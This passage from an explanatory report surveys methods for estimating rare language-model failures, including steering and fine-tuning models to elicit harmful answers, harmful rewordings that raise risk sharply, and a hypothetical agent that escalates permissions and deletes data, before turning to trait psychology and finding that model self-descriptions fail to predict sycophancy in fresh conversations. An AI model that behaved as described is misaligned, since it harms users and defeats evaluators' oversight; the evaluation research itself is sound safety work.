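Here D measures how much the mix of routes differs between the two models, and is zero if the mixes are identical. In the example, the first term in the brackets is 4 and the second is about 250,000. The estimate therefore has 25 times the variance of ordinary sampling, even though the proposal shows the behaviour 2,000 times as often.

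Testers often check a proposal by calculating how evenly the observed weights are spread. Yang and colleagues use such a check but warn that it can't show that the proposal covers routes nobody has observed. Comparing several proposals built in different ways may help, since one may often take a route that another rarely or never takes, but they could all miss the same route.

Long outputs make the weights harder to control because the ratios for individual tokens multiply. If the original model gives every token in an output a probability 10 per cent higher than the proposal does, the weight is about 117 after 50 tokens and about 10⁴¹ after 1,000.

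### Harmful answers to 313 requests

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling against brute-force results. They already had 10,000 ordinary answers from each model to each of 313 harmful requests. As the number of answers per request grew, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6 to 74 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent for Olmo-3-7B, the model with the fewest such requests. Brute force took more than three million answers per model, too many to repeat for every new model or wording.

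Angell and colleagues built the proposals by activation steering, which shifts the numbers a model computes internally as it writes, so that harmful answers become more common. A stronger shift produces more harmful answers but also more uneven weights. They therefore allowed the proposal to stay partly mixed with the original model, and used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings expected to give the most stable estimates. They used one proposal for all the requests to a given model.

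The estimates generally matched those from brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The reduction was largest where the behaviour was rarest. According to Angell and colleagues, 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and invented facts. They measured each of these with 20 leading but harmless questions.

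The comparison provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000, because the brute-force estimates are unreliable there. Angell and colleagues excluded requests that produced no harmful answer among 10,000 ordinary ones. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 has only a 9.5 per cent chance of being included. If it is included, its brute-force estimate is at least one in 10,000, which is ten times too high, so a correct estimate from importance sampling would look wrong.

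Angell and colleagues' method takes less compute per request, so they could study how much the wording matters. Another model, Grok-3, wrote 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 requests. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28 per cent with the worst rewording. The rewordings with the highest estimates soon produced harmful answers under ordinary sampling, which supports those estimates. Nobody has checked the low estimate in this way, and it could be too low if the method missed a route to a harmful answer. But even if it were 1,000 times too low, the rewording would still have raised the risk about 2,000-fold.

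A single wording is therefore a poor guide to a model's behaviour in use, but measurements of many wordings can support a forecast. Angell and colleagues measured behaviour frequency (the share of queries above a given elicitation probability) on 30 per cent of the 7,725 rewordings and used it to accurately forecast the worst cases among the other 70 per cent. The test was easy because they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request in the second group also had rewordings in the first, and because the second group was little more than twice as large. The result shows that the measured probabilities are good enough to use in forecasts, but not that such forecasts hold for new kinds of request or much larger deployments.

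### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events in September 2026. They argue that methods like Angell and colleagues' need examples of the behaviour to build or adjust the proposal, and that these examples are hard to find when the behaviour is very rare. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, instead trains the proposal by changing the model's weights. The training rewards progress towards the event and penalises departures from the original model's token probabilities. The penalty increases when the importance weights become too uneven.

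The signal that measures progress does not have to match the event exactly. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A signal that responds to every delete command would also favour failed attempts, which waste samples but do not bias the estimate because the judge later discards them. A signal that did not respond to some ways of deleting data would be worse, because the proposal could then fail to sample them.

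Yang and colleagues tested much simpler events than this. Most were the appearance of one chosen token anywhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. Others required three tokens, or a profanity score above some threshold. They could check their estimates because the events were simple. At every step, a language model gives a probability for each possible next token, including those it does not produce, so they could calculate a reference value for the chance that a token appears without waiting for it to appear. For the rarest events in 50-token texts, the standard error of this value was below 1 per cent.

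They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and Gemma-2, which has 2.6 billion. For GPT-2 Small, the table shows how many samples each method needed for 95 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth, and the factor by which Iterative Unalignment reduced total computing.

| Event | Probability | Ordinary samples | Samples after training | Saving, including training |
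|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token within 50 (average of ten events) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| Three tokens in a set order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| The same three tokens in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| Three common words in a set order | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | None (59 times the cost) |

For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the average saving was more than 800-fold at every text length and level of accuracy that Yang and colleagues report. The saving was far smaller for events that required several tokens, particularly when these could appear in any order, because the proposal had to cover more ways for the event to occur. For common events, training took more computation than it saved. With ten-token texts and similarly rare events, the larger model, Gemma-2, needed about four times as many samples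 as GPT-2 Small, perhaps because its vocabulary is five times as large.

These results show that importance sampling can work for events as rare as one in a billion when the event is easy to define and progress towards it is easy to measure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses a different method, which repeatedly makes small changes to an output and keeps those that favour a high score. When Yang and colleagues gave that method somewhat more computing power than their own, it found no events rarer than about one in 100,000.

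### Copying the promising outputs

A tester can also produce more cases without building a proposal model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that scientists first used to simulate how proteins bind to each other. The original model still writes every token, but testers pause it at intervals to copy promising partial outputs and drop some of the others.

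Suppose that a model begins 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After 20 tokens, two of them look as though they may turn toxic. The tester replaces those two with 50 copies and divides their combined weight of 0.02 equally, giving each copy a weight of 0.0004. The tester also keeps 50 of the other 98, chosen at random, and divides the remaining weight of 0.98 among them. The model then continues all 100 answers independently. If five of the copies turn toxic and none of the others do, the estimated probability of a toxic answer is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. At that rate, the two original answers would have produced only 0.2 toxic answers on average without the copying.

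Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the partial outputs. But poor grouping makes it less precise, as they show in a test on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. The model produced a toxic continuation of one story about 1.24 times in 100,000. Each run used 14,336 samples, and the figures for ordinary sampling are calculated from the true rate.

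| Method | Mean estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Proposal built as in Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.7 | 11% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score | 1.86 | 4.8 | 6% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by internal activations and later by score | 1.29 | 2.0 | 3% |

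The best version needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same variance. Toxicity scores alone worked less well, probably because a story's opening words are a poor guide to how it will end, whereas the model's internal activations can contain earlier signs. Even the best version's estimates typically varied by more than the probability being estimated. The reference rate is based on only 13 toxic stories among about a million, so small differences between the average estimates mean little.

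Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests. The version that used internal activations came closer to the reference rates than the method of Angell and colleagues did. But the rates in the main comparison were between 0.25 and 3.8 per cent, high enough that ordinary sampling would produce about 3 to 39 cases in the 1,024 samples allowed.

The method has a clearer advantage when testers change their definition of misbehaviour after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000, and recalculated the estimates from the original samples. The weighted ensemble's estimates ranged from 28.5 to 33.0. The proposal based on the work of Angell and colleagues gave only 12.1, because it favoured outputs that met the old definition and undersampled many that met only the new one.

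### Dividing a rare event into steps

The methods of Angell, Yang, Liu and their colleagues all fix the input and measure how often random sampling from the model produces the behaviour, so they cannot reveal a critical situation that no tester has thought of. When testers have staged a situation, its contribution to the overall failure rate still depends on its share of the deployment distribution. If they estimate that share ten times too high, their estimate of the contribution will also be ten times too high.

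Wu and Hilton studied rare inputs more directly. They estimated how often a random input makes a model choose one particular token. The model always chooses its most probable token, so all the randomness comes from the input. Their importance-sampling methods search for inputs that produce the token and reweight them. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the internal activations from each ordinary input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so that n inputs yield n² combinations. This assumes that the two parts vary independently, which they may not do in real activations.

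Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, approach the problem through multilevel splitting. They trace its use on neural networks to Webb and colleagues, who applied it to image models in 2019. Multilevel splitting needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to causing the event. If L₁, L₂ and so on are increasing levels of the score s, up to the level at which the event occurs, then

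P(event) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₃ | s ≥ L₂) × …

One method divides an event with a probability of one in a billion into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, it discards the samples that fall below a threshold, copies the others and varies the copies at random without letting them drop back below the threshold. Small errors can accumulate across the steps. If each of the nine estimated probabilities is 10 per cent too low, the final estimate is only 39 per cent of the true value.

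Text is hard to vary by small amounts, so Parulekar and Liu vary the model's internal activations instead. They fit a statistical distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, and use it to keep the varied activations realistic. But the fitted distribution may be wrong in its tail, and some of the varied activations may not correspond to any possible text.

Researchers compared three estimation methods on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, using models with one, two or four layers, whereas modern language models have dozens. Importance sampling over inputs often found no examples of the rarest events and so estimated their probability as zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zero estimates but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest events. Multilevel splitting had less overall bias, but its errors varied more from one token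 to another.

### Scoring the estimates

Which of these methods is best depends on how testers measure error. Squared error is a poor measure for rare events, because a method that always returned zero would have a tiny squared error on a one-in-a-billion event. Dividing the error by the true probability before squaring it still favours estimates that are too low. Yang and colleagues note that an estimate of zero then has an error of 1, while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81. In one of their tests, the event with the worst estimates showed the largest apparent improvement over ordinary sampling, because most of the estimates were far too low. They instead measure error in orders of magnitude, report the bound that 95 per cent of estimates stay within, and treat an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

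Parulekar and Liu propose a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting their honest estimate. For a true probability q and an estimate e, the penalty is

∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = e

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α determines how much more underestimates are penalised than overestimates. If ε is negligible and α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low receives the same penalty as one ten times too high. Raising α to 2 makes the low estimate's penalty about 4.8 times the high one's. Parulekar and Liu also adjust the penalties so that an error by a given factor counts about equally for common and rare events.

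The choice of α changed which method performed best. With equal penalties, multilevel splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With α at 2, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model that could do permanent damage might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate, but a less biased method would be better for deciding which of a thousand possible faults to investigate first.

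### Obstacles to measuring frontier agents

These methods estimate the probabilities of short outputs from fairly small models, and several obstacles make them hard to apply to the most capable agents. The first is access. Activation steering and Iterative Unalignment require a model's internal activations or weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their leading models. Importance sampling also needs the probability of every token under the original model. Developers have all of this for their own models, but outside evaluators usually do not. Weighted ensemble sampling can work without this access by grouping outputs by score alone, if testers can make the model continue from a partial output, but this version did worse than ordinary sampling on the toxic story.

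The length of an agent's work is a harder problem, and better access would not solve it. An agent may write many thousands of tokens of reasoning and commands, while Yang and colleagues tested outputs of at most 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models without separate reasoning, but they show how to extend their formula to longer work. The tester treats the reasoning and the answer as one output and multiplies the weights of successive turns. Responses from users or tools do not affect the weight, because a user or tool is equally likely to give a particular response to a message whichever model sent the message. The formula is correct for work of any length, but the weights of long runs may vary too much for the estimate to be useful.

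Testers would also struggle to verify the results. Measuring a failure rate of one in a million to within about 10 per cent by ordinary sampling would take 100 million runs, which would cost $1 billion at ten dollars a run. Yang and colleagues could check much rarer events cheaply because they could read a token's probability directly from the model. Testers can't do that for an event like "the agent deleted important data".

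Importance sampling does not reduce the error that an unreliable judge adds to the estimate. In the earlier example, about 400 of the 500 samples from the proposal are harmless. Their average weight is about 1.25, compared with 0.0005 for a real case, because they are typical of the original model. Wrongly flagging one of average weight raises the estimate by 1.25/500, or 0.0025, which is 25 times the true probability. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000 would raise the estimate by 0.001 on average, the same as in ordinary sampling. Having a person check the flagged outputs with the most weight would remove the largest of these errors.

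## How well do personality traits predict rare acts in people?

Importance sampling measures how often a model misbehaves in a situation that testers have already staged. Testers would save a lot of work if they could measure how honest or careful a model is in general and infer how it would act in other situations. Psychologists have argued for about a century over whether this works for people. They define a trait as a relatively stable difference between individuals that shows across many situations. Most of their evidence concerns common behaviour, such as talking at parties or cheating at school, so applying it to rare acts takes some arithmetic.

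### Children who cheated

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. For example, a child might have the answer key at hand while marking their own test. Time magazine reported that in tests May ran with 245 pupils at a Manhattan school, 3 per cent cheated even when teachers watched so closely that cheating was almost impossible, and more did so when teachers left the room or stopped paying attention.

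If honesty were one broad trait, the children who cheated in one test should also have cheated in the others. Psychologists measure this consistency with a correlation, which is 1 if two measures rise together perfectly and zero if they have no linear relation. Walter Mischel reviewed Hartshorne and May's work and several similar studies in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) reports that the correlations between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another were consistently no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. Mischel later wrote that researchers had looked for consistency in the wrong places by expecting people to keep the same rank order from one situation to the next.

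The book started a dispute that lasted more than two decades. Some psychologists concluded that the situation matters far more than the person. In *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter in a W. W. Norton textbook, the psychologist David Funder argues that a correlation of 0.4 is not small. He and a colleague recalculated the results of three classic experiments on the power of situations and found effects of about the same size. Being in a hurry, for example, had a correlation of −0.39 with helping a stranger. Funder also says that a correlation of 0.4 lets an employer predict correctly about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. But the 70 per cent figure assumes that about half of people do the thing being predicted, which is not true of rare acts.

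### What an average can predict

In 1979, Seymour Epstein gave the most influential reply to Mischel. He showed that averages of a person's behaviour become more reliable as they cover more occasions. A single act depends on many passing influences, such as mood or a bad night's sleep, which tend to cancel out in an average. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* distinguishes stable behaviour, which is similar at different times in the same kind of situation, from consistent behaviour, which is similar across different situations. If a child copies in every arithmetic test but never steals, the child's behaviour is stable but not consistent.

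How much averaging helps depends on r, the typical correlation between two single acts. If researchers score each act so that its variance is 1, the sum of k acts has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r. The reliability of the average, meaning its expected correlation with another average over k different situations, is then

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which is more than a century old. The sum also has a covariance of kr with one further act, so the average's correlation with that act is

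r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

The table gives both results when r is 0.20.

| Situations in the average | Reliability of the average | Correlation with one further act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 |

An average over 25 situations would therefore be highly reliable, since an average over 25 other situations would rank people in almost the same order. But it would only modestly predict what any of them did next. Observing more situations hardly helps, because the correlation with one further act can never exceed the square root of r. The rest of the variation comes from the particular act and its circumstances.

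Funder argues that people usually want to know how someone will act in general, for example when they choose a roommate or an employee. That is a fair defence of traits for most purposes, but an employer who fears that an accountant will empty the company's bank account cares far more about that one act than about how the accountant usually behaves.

The correlation for a rare act would be lower still, even if the trait mattered enormously. If the one person in 1,000 with the highest score for dishonesty commits a certain fraud and nobody else does, the trait determines exactly who commits it. Yet the correlation between the trait and the fraud is only about 0.11, because scores also vary widely among the other 999 people. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that a trait has nothing to do with a rare act.

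### If-then patterns

*A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) argues that averaging a person's behaviour discards much of what is most distinctive about them, which is how their behaviour changes with the situation. It compares averages to climate records, which show that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles but don't explain changes in the weather. It looks for personality in if-then patterns, in which a person reliably does one thing if A happens and another if B happens.

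Their main evidence comes from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. They recorded how the child behaved when another child teased or threatened them, when another child made a friendly approach, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers then compared each child with the camp's average for the same situation. This removed the effect of the situation, such as any tendency for children to be more aggressive after teasing than after praise.

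Next, they split each child's records into two sets and correlated the child's five scores in one set with the same five scores in the other. If the remaining variation had been noise, these correlations would have averaged zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. One child was much more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. A second child was most aggressive in response to friendly approaches and unremarkable after warnings. Someone who knew only the two children's average levels of aggression would expect outbursts in the wrong situations.

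These patterns are only moderately stable, and each covers five situations that came up often. Even 167 hours of observation per child was too little to measure the stability of rarer behaviour. Only one child was physically aggressive after praise from an adult all summer, so the researchers could not calculate how stable the five-situation patterns of physical aggression were.

Mischel and Shoda also reanalysed a study of 63 college students, in which observers recorded conscientious behaviour in places such as classrooms and dormitories. Students who described themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than other students. But their if-then patterns had a stability of nearly 0.5, while those of the other students had almost none. People who call themselves consistent may therefore be right in the sense that they follow a stable pattern, even if they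 don't act the same way everywhere.

### Traits as distributions

Fleeson treats a trait as a whole distribution of behaviour. In his studies, participants might rate their current behaviour from 1 to 7 several times a day for a few weeks on five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. (Researchers also test language models with questionnaires about these traits, or close versions of them.) A typical person's ratings varied more between occasions than average ratings varied between people. Yet people's averages for one week usually had a correlation of around 0.9 with their averages for another. Fleeson concludes that the situationists were right that traits predict behaviour poorly at a single moment, but that traits do predict how a person behaves on average over time.

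*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites estimates that only 18 to 33 per cent of the variance in such momentary ratings lies between people, with the rest lying within each person. *How Stable, Really?* quotes a later conclusion by Fleeson and a colleague that the typical person "routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states", which means that a careful person, for example, is sometimes careless.

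Some of the stability from week to week may come from routine. Someone's average behaviour could stay steady just because they see the same colleagues and do the same tasks every week, and they might act quite differently after losing their job.

### Strong situations and relevant ones

Psychologists call a situation strong when almost everyone responds to it in the same way, and weak when it leaves people free to respond differently. Strong situations reveal little about anyone's traits. Daring and cautious drivers both stop at a red traffic light, for example, and 97 per cent of the pupils in May's closely supervised classroom did not cheat.

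Even people who are free to act as they like need an occasion to express a trait, a principle called trait activation. An unsupervised child, for example, cannot show a willingness to cheat if there is no test to cheat on. A situation is trait-relevant if it contains cues that provide such an occasion. *Situation Trait Relevance, Trait Expression, and Cross-Situational Consistency* (Tett and Guterman, 2000) tested trait activation with written scenarios and five traits, including risk-taking and empathy. Participants rated their own traits and reported what they would do in each scenario, and judges rated how relevant the scenarios were to the traits. Traits predicted participants' intentions better in the scenarios that the judges considered more relevant.

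This supports the principle, but only for what people say they would do. Measurements of extraversion and neuroticism in daily life provide very weak evidence that the link between trait and behaviour changes with the context. The effect may be clearer for honesty or courage, which people can show only in certain situations, than for extraversion, which they can show around almost anyone.

The supervised classroom was relevant to honesty but too strong a situation to reveal much about it. A similar problem arises whenever people know that someone is assessing them. Psychologists who study work distinguish typical performance, which is what people do day after day, from maximum performance, which is what they do in a short test when they know they are being tested and try their best. *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance* (Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli, 1988) compared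 the everyday speed of supermarket cashiers with their speed in such a test and found only a weak relation. The test showed how fast cashiers could work but revealed much less about how fast they usually chose to work. Likewise, an honesty test that applicants recognise can show whether they know the honest answer, but even a habitual thief might know it.

### How a small shift changes the tail

A threshold model can show how a trait might affect rare acts despite these low correlations. It assumes that some quantity, such as a person's temptation to steal minus their resistance to it, is normally distributed across occasions. The person steals whenever this quantity exceeds a threshold, which is low for taking a pen from the office and very high for emptying the company's account.

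Now compare an average person with someone whose whole distribution lies half a standard deviation higher.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average person's mean | Average person, acts per million occasions | Shifted person, acts per million occasions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158,655 | 308,538 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 22,750 | 66,807 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 6,210 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 32 | 233 | 7.3 |
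| 5 | 0.29 | 3.4 | 11.9 |

The ratio grows because the normal curve falls by a larger proportion with each step away from its centre. If the shift is δ, the shifted curve is e^(δt − δ²/2) times as high as the original at threshold t. For δ = 0.5, this is about 1.5 at the first threshold in the table and 6.5 at the fourth. The ratios in the table are slightly larger because they include everything beyond the threshold.

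A shift of half a standard deviation is realistic. When single acts correlate at 0.20 with one another, about a fifth of the variance is between people, which is close to the lower end of the estimates for momentary ratings, and the rest is within them. The standard deviation of people's averages is then √(0.2/0.8), or half, of the standard deviation within one person. Someone one standard deviation above average in the trait would therefore commit an act with a threshold of 4 about once in 4,300 occasions, compared with once in 32,000 for an average person. Nobody could use the trait to predict when someone would commit the act, but an employer who hired 10,000 people with the higher trait level instead of 10,000 average people would notice the difference.

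The frequency of rare acts depends on the spread of a person's behaviour as well as its average. If someone has a typical average but a spread 10 per cent wider than normal, the share of occasions above the first threshold rises only from 15.9 to 18.2 per cent, but the share above the fourth rises from 32 to about 138 per million. Fleeson reports that people differ reliably in how variable their behaviour is, so two people with equal averages may have unequal tails, which a test that reports only the average would miss.

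The model's weakness is that nobody has checked it this far from the centre of the distribution. Someone who rated their behaviour five times a day would take about 17 years to record 32,000 occasions, and the studies last a few weeks. Their data show the middle and rough width of each person's distribution, but any estimate beyond that relies on assuming a normal curve.

### When the tail has a different cause

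The calculation fails if serious acts do not lie on the same scale as minor ones. Suppose that among a million employees, 32 would steal a large sum because of their general dishonesty, and another 500 would do so because of a sudden gambling debt, however honest they had been before. Raising everyone's general dishonesty by half a standard deviation would increase the first group to 233 and leave the second unchanged. The total would rise by 38 per cent, from 532 to 733, rather than sevenfold. Measuring small thefts would then do little to predict who would commit large ones. It could even mislead, because an employee planning a large fraud has a good reason to avoid small thefts.

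An act can also be rare because the situation that would lead most people to do it is rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants believed that they were giving electric shocks to an innocent person in another room. Under pressure from an authority figure, 65 per cent gave the highest level of shock, which they had reason to think was lethal. Presumably, almost none of them would have done this in ordinary life. When two authority figures gave conflicting orders, the participants stopped at once or after one more shock. Knowing what the authority figures were saying would have predicted the participants' behaviour much better than a trait score for cruelty.

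In another experiment, 70 per cent of people who were alone tried to help a woman they heard fall and scream in the next room, compared with 7 per cent of those who sat beside a stranger who did nothing. The encyclopedia also records doubts about how far such experiments apply outside the laboratory. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression. This does not directly contradict the experiment, because on average about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened.

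According to the encyclopedia, very few psychologists now accept the situationists' original claims. Even the philosophers who revived those claims accepted that people behave stably in narrow kinds of situation, but they denied that most people behave consistently across different situations that call for the same virtue. Consistency across situations matters more for predicting rare acts, because usually nobody has seen the person face the situation in question.

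### Tests of honesty at work

Employers have tried to predict harmful conduct by giving job applicants questionnaires called integrity tests. Some have direct questions about past dishonesty and attitudes to theft, while others measure broader traits such as reliability and respect for rules. Researchers then compare the scores with later theft, absence, rule-breaking and other harmful conduct. These studies are the closest thing in psychology to a large trial of whether a trait measure predicts misbehaviour.

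Two large reviews disagree about how well integrity tests predict harmful conduct and job performance. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 correlations and estimated that test scores correlate on average 0.47 with harmful conduct and 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. Funder uses the second figure to show that a correlation of 0.4 is realistic. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) used stricter standards for including studies, partly because much of the earlier evidence came from unpublished work by companies that sell the tests. It estimated correlations of 0.32 with harmful conduct and 0.15 with job performance.

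| Measure of harmful conduct (Van Iddekinge and colleagues) | Average correlation with test scores |
|---|---|
| All measures | 0.32 |
| Employees' own reports | 0.42 |
| Employers' records | 0.15 |
| Reports by other people | 0.11 |

All these figures include corrections for errors in measuring conduct or performance. The 1993 estimates also include a correction for employers hiring only some applicants, and this raises the estimates. Ones and colleagues disputed the later review and continued to defend the tests.

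The gap between employees' own reports and employers' records has two plausible explanations. People who admit to dishonest attitudes on a test may also be more willing to admit to dishonest acts, which would make the 0.42 correlation with self-reports too high. Employers' records contain only the misconduct that someone noticed, which would make the 0.15 correlation with those records too low. The true correlation probably lies between these figures, but the published correlations aren't enough to determine where.

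Even a modest correlation could be valuable for predicting rare acts if the threshold model holds. For example, suppose that a test's scores correlate at 0.3 with an underlying tendency to steal, and that one employee in 1,000 commits a serious theft. About 1.7 in 1,000 applicants who score one standard deviation worse than average would commit such a theft, compared with about 0.19 in 1,000 of those who score one standard deviation better, a ninefold difference. An employer who rejected everyone at least one standard deviation worse than average, or 16 per cent of applicants, would avoid about half of the serious thefts. For each thief it rejected, it would also reject more than 300 people who would not have committed such a theft.

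Whether real tests perform this well depends on whether serious theft has the same causes as everyday misconduct. Ones and colleagues found that integrity tests predicted a broad range of disruptive conduct better than they predicted theft alone. Part of that difference could arise because employers rarely detect theft, which would weaken the correlation even if the causes were the same.

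## Do trait measures predict what language models do?

A score on an integrity test, like other measures of human traits, means little until researchers know how other people score and how those people behave. A language model is a single set of weights that can write as a cautious accountant in one conversation and a reckless trader in the next. Researchers must therefore decide what to count as an individual before they can measure its traits.

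Some researchers compare different models. This is the closest equivalent to comparing people, but a typical study has only 10 to 25 models, and several often come from the same company. Others compare one model under different instructions or in different characters, which gives them as many "individuals" as they like, all with the same weights. A third approach is to compare a model before and after training. The choice of comparison matters because a company deciding between two models needs to know which is more likely to cheat, but once it has chosen, it needs to know when that model will cheat.

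People who describe themselves as careful on a questionnaire can draw on memories of being careful. A model usually has no record of its past conversations, so its answers can reflect only its training and the current prompt.

### General traits and specific intentions

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, June 2026) compared two kinds of questionnaire on 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a standard inventory of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), which uses general statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The second was based on the theory of planned behaviour, which treats a person's intention as the immediate cause of an act. Its questions were about one specific behaviour, for example whether the model intended to turn over cards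 carefully in a particular game. In people, stated intentions correlate with later behaviour at about 0.47.

The models then did four tasks. In a card game, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked for an answer to a moral dilemma, presented a conflicting opinion and counted how often the model changed its answer. To measure honesty, they asked factual questions and compared the model's confidence before and after it reviewed its answers. The last task was a text version of an implicit bias test, which measures how readily someone links social groups with stereotypes.

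Each questionnaire about intentions described a policy, such as avoiding losses in the card game, and the researchers scored how closely the model's choices followed that policy. They used two policies per task and 27 combinations of system prompt, random seed and temperature (which controls how random the sampling is), giving 54 observations per model for each task. They calculated correlations within each model, so the "individuals" were different settings of one model.

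| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour in the three tasks that people can deliberately control. This is similar to the human figure, although that figure compares individuals. The Big Five predicted almost nothing, and even the best trait for each of these tasks had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a behaviour, three were statistically significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and only one of those three was in the expected direction.

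The average of 0.40 leaves out the implicit bias task, and including it lowers the average to 0.25. On that task, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. The researchers had expected this because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. An evaluator who relied on the models' stated intentions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about their bias.

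### What collapsed in separate conversations

A developer would normally question a model in one conversation and deploy it in others, so the separate conversations are the more realistic test. There, the link between stated intention and sycophancy disappeared. The models described themselves much as before but behaved differently. Several models almost never gave in to disagreement when their questionnaire answers were still in the conversation, but gave in 75 to 100 per cent of the time in a fresh one. The questionnaire had apparently worked as an instruction to be independent, so a safety test run in the same conversation would have missed the sycophancy that users would encounter.

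Most of the correlation for honesty remained in separate conversations, but a few models account for it. Three models had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven had correlations of 0.15 or less. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation. Qwen3-235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

Kocielnik and colleagues also had each model play 30 characters, to test whether a stable identity would restore the link between self-description and behaviour. The models' self-descriptions became more varied and more consistent between conversations, but no model's behaviour came to match them. A company that tells its model to be a careful adviser may therefore get one that reliably describes itself as careful without acting more carefully.

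*The Personality Illusion* (Han et al., 2025), an earlier study by largely the same team, reported a similar gap. According to Kocielnik and colleagues, models in that study gave coherent personality profiles that did not predict their choices in behavioural tasks. The study measured broad traits, and did so in separate conversations from the tasks, so it could not show which of these caused the gap. The later results suggest that both matter, since Big Five scores did not predict behaviour even within one conversation, and the specific questions did not predict it for some tasks when asked in a separate conversation.

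The comparison favours the specific questions because they name the behaviour the researchers then measure. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test this advantage. But such questions are of limited use for detecting rare failures, because an evaluator has to think of an act, such as deleting a log entry, before asking a model whether it intends to do it. Broad traits are attractive because they might warn of acts nobody has thought of, but in this study they did not predict even the acts the researchers had chosen.

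Broad traits may be more useful for comparing models with one another. Models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks in the card game, as the researchers had predicted from studies of humans. However, models with higher openness showed more implicit bias, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The study tested eight combinations of trait and task on only 11 models, so neither result is strong evidence.

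### How stable are the answers?

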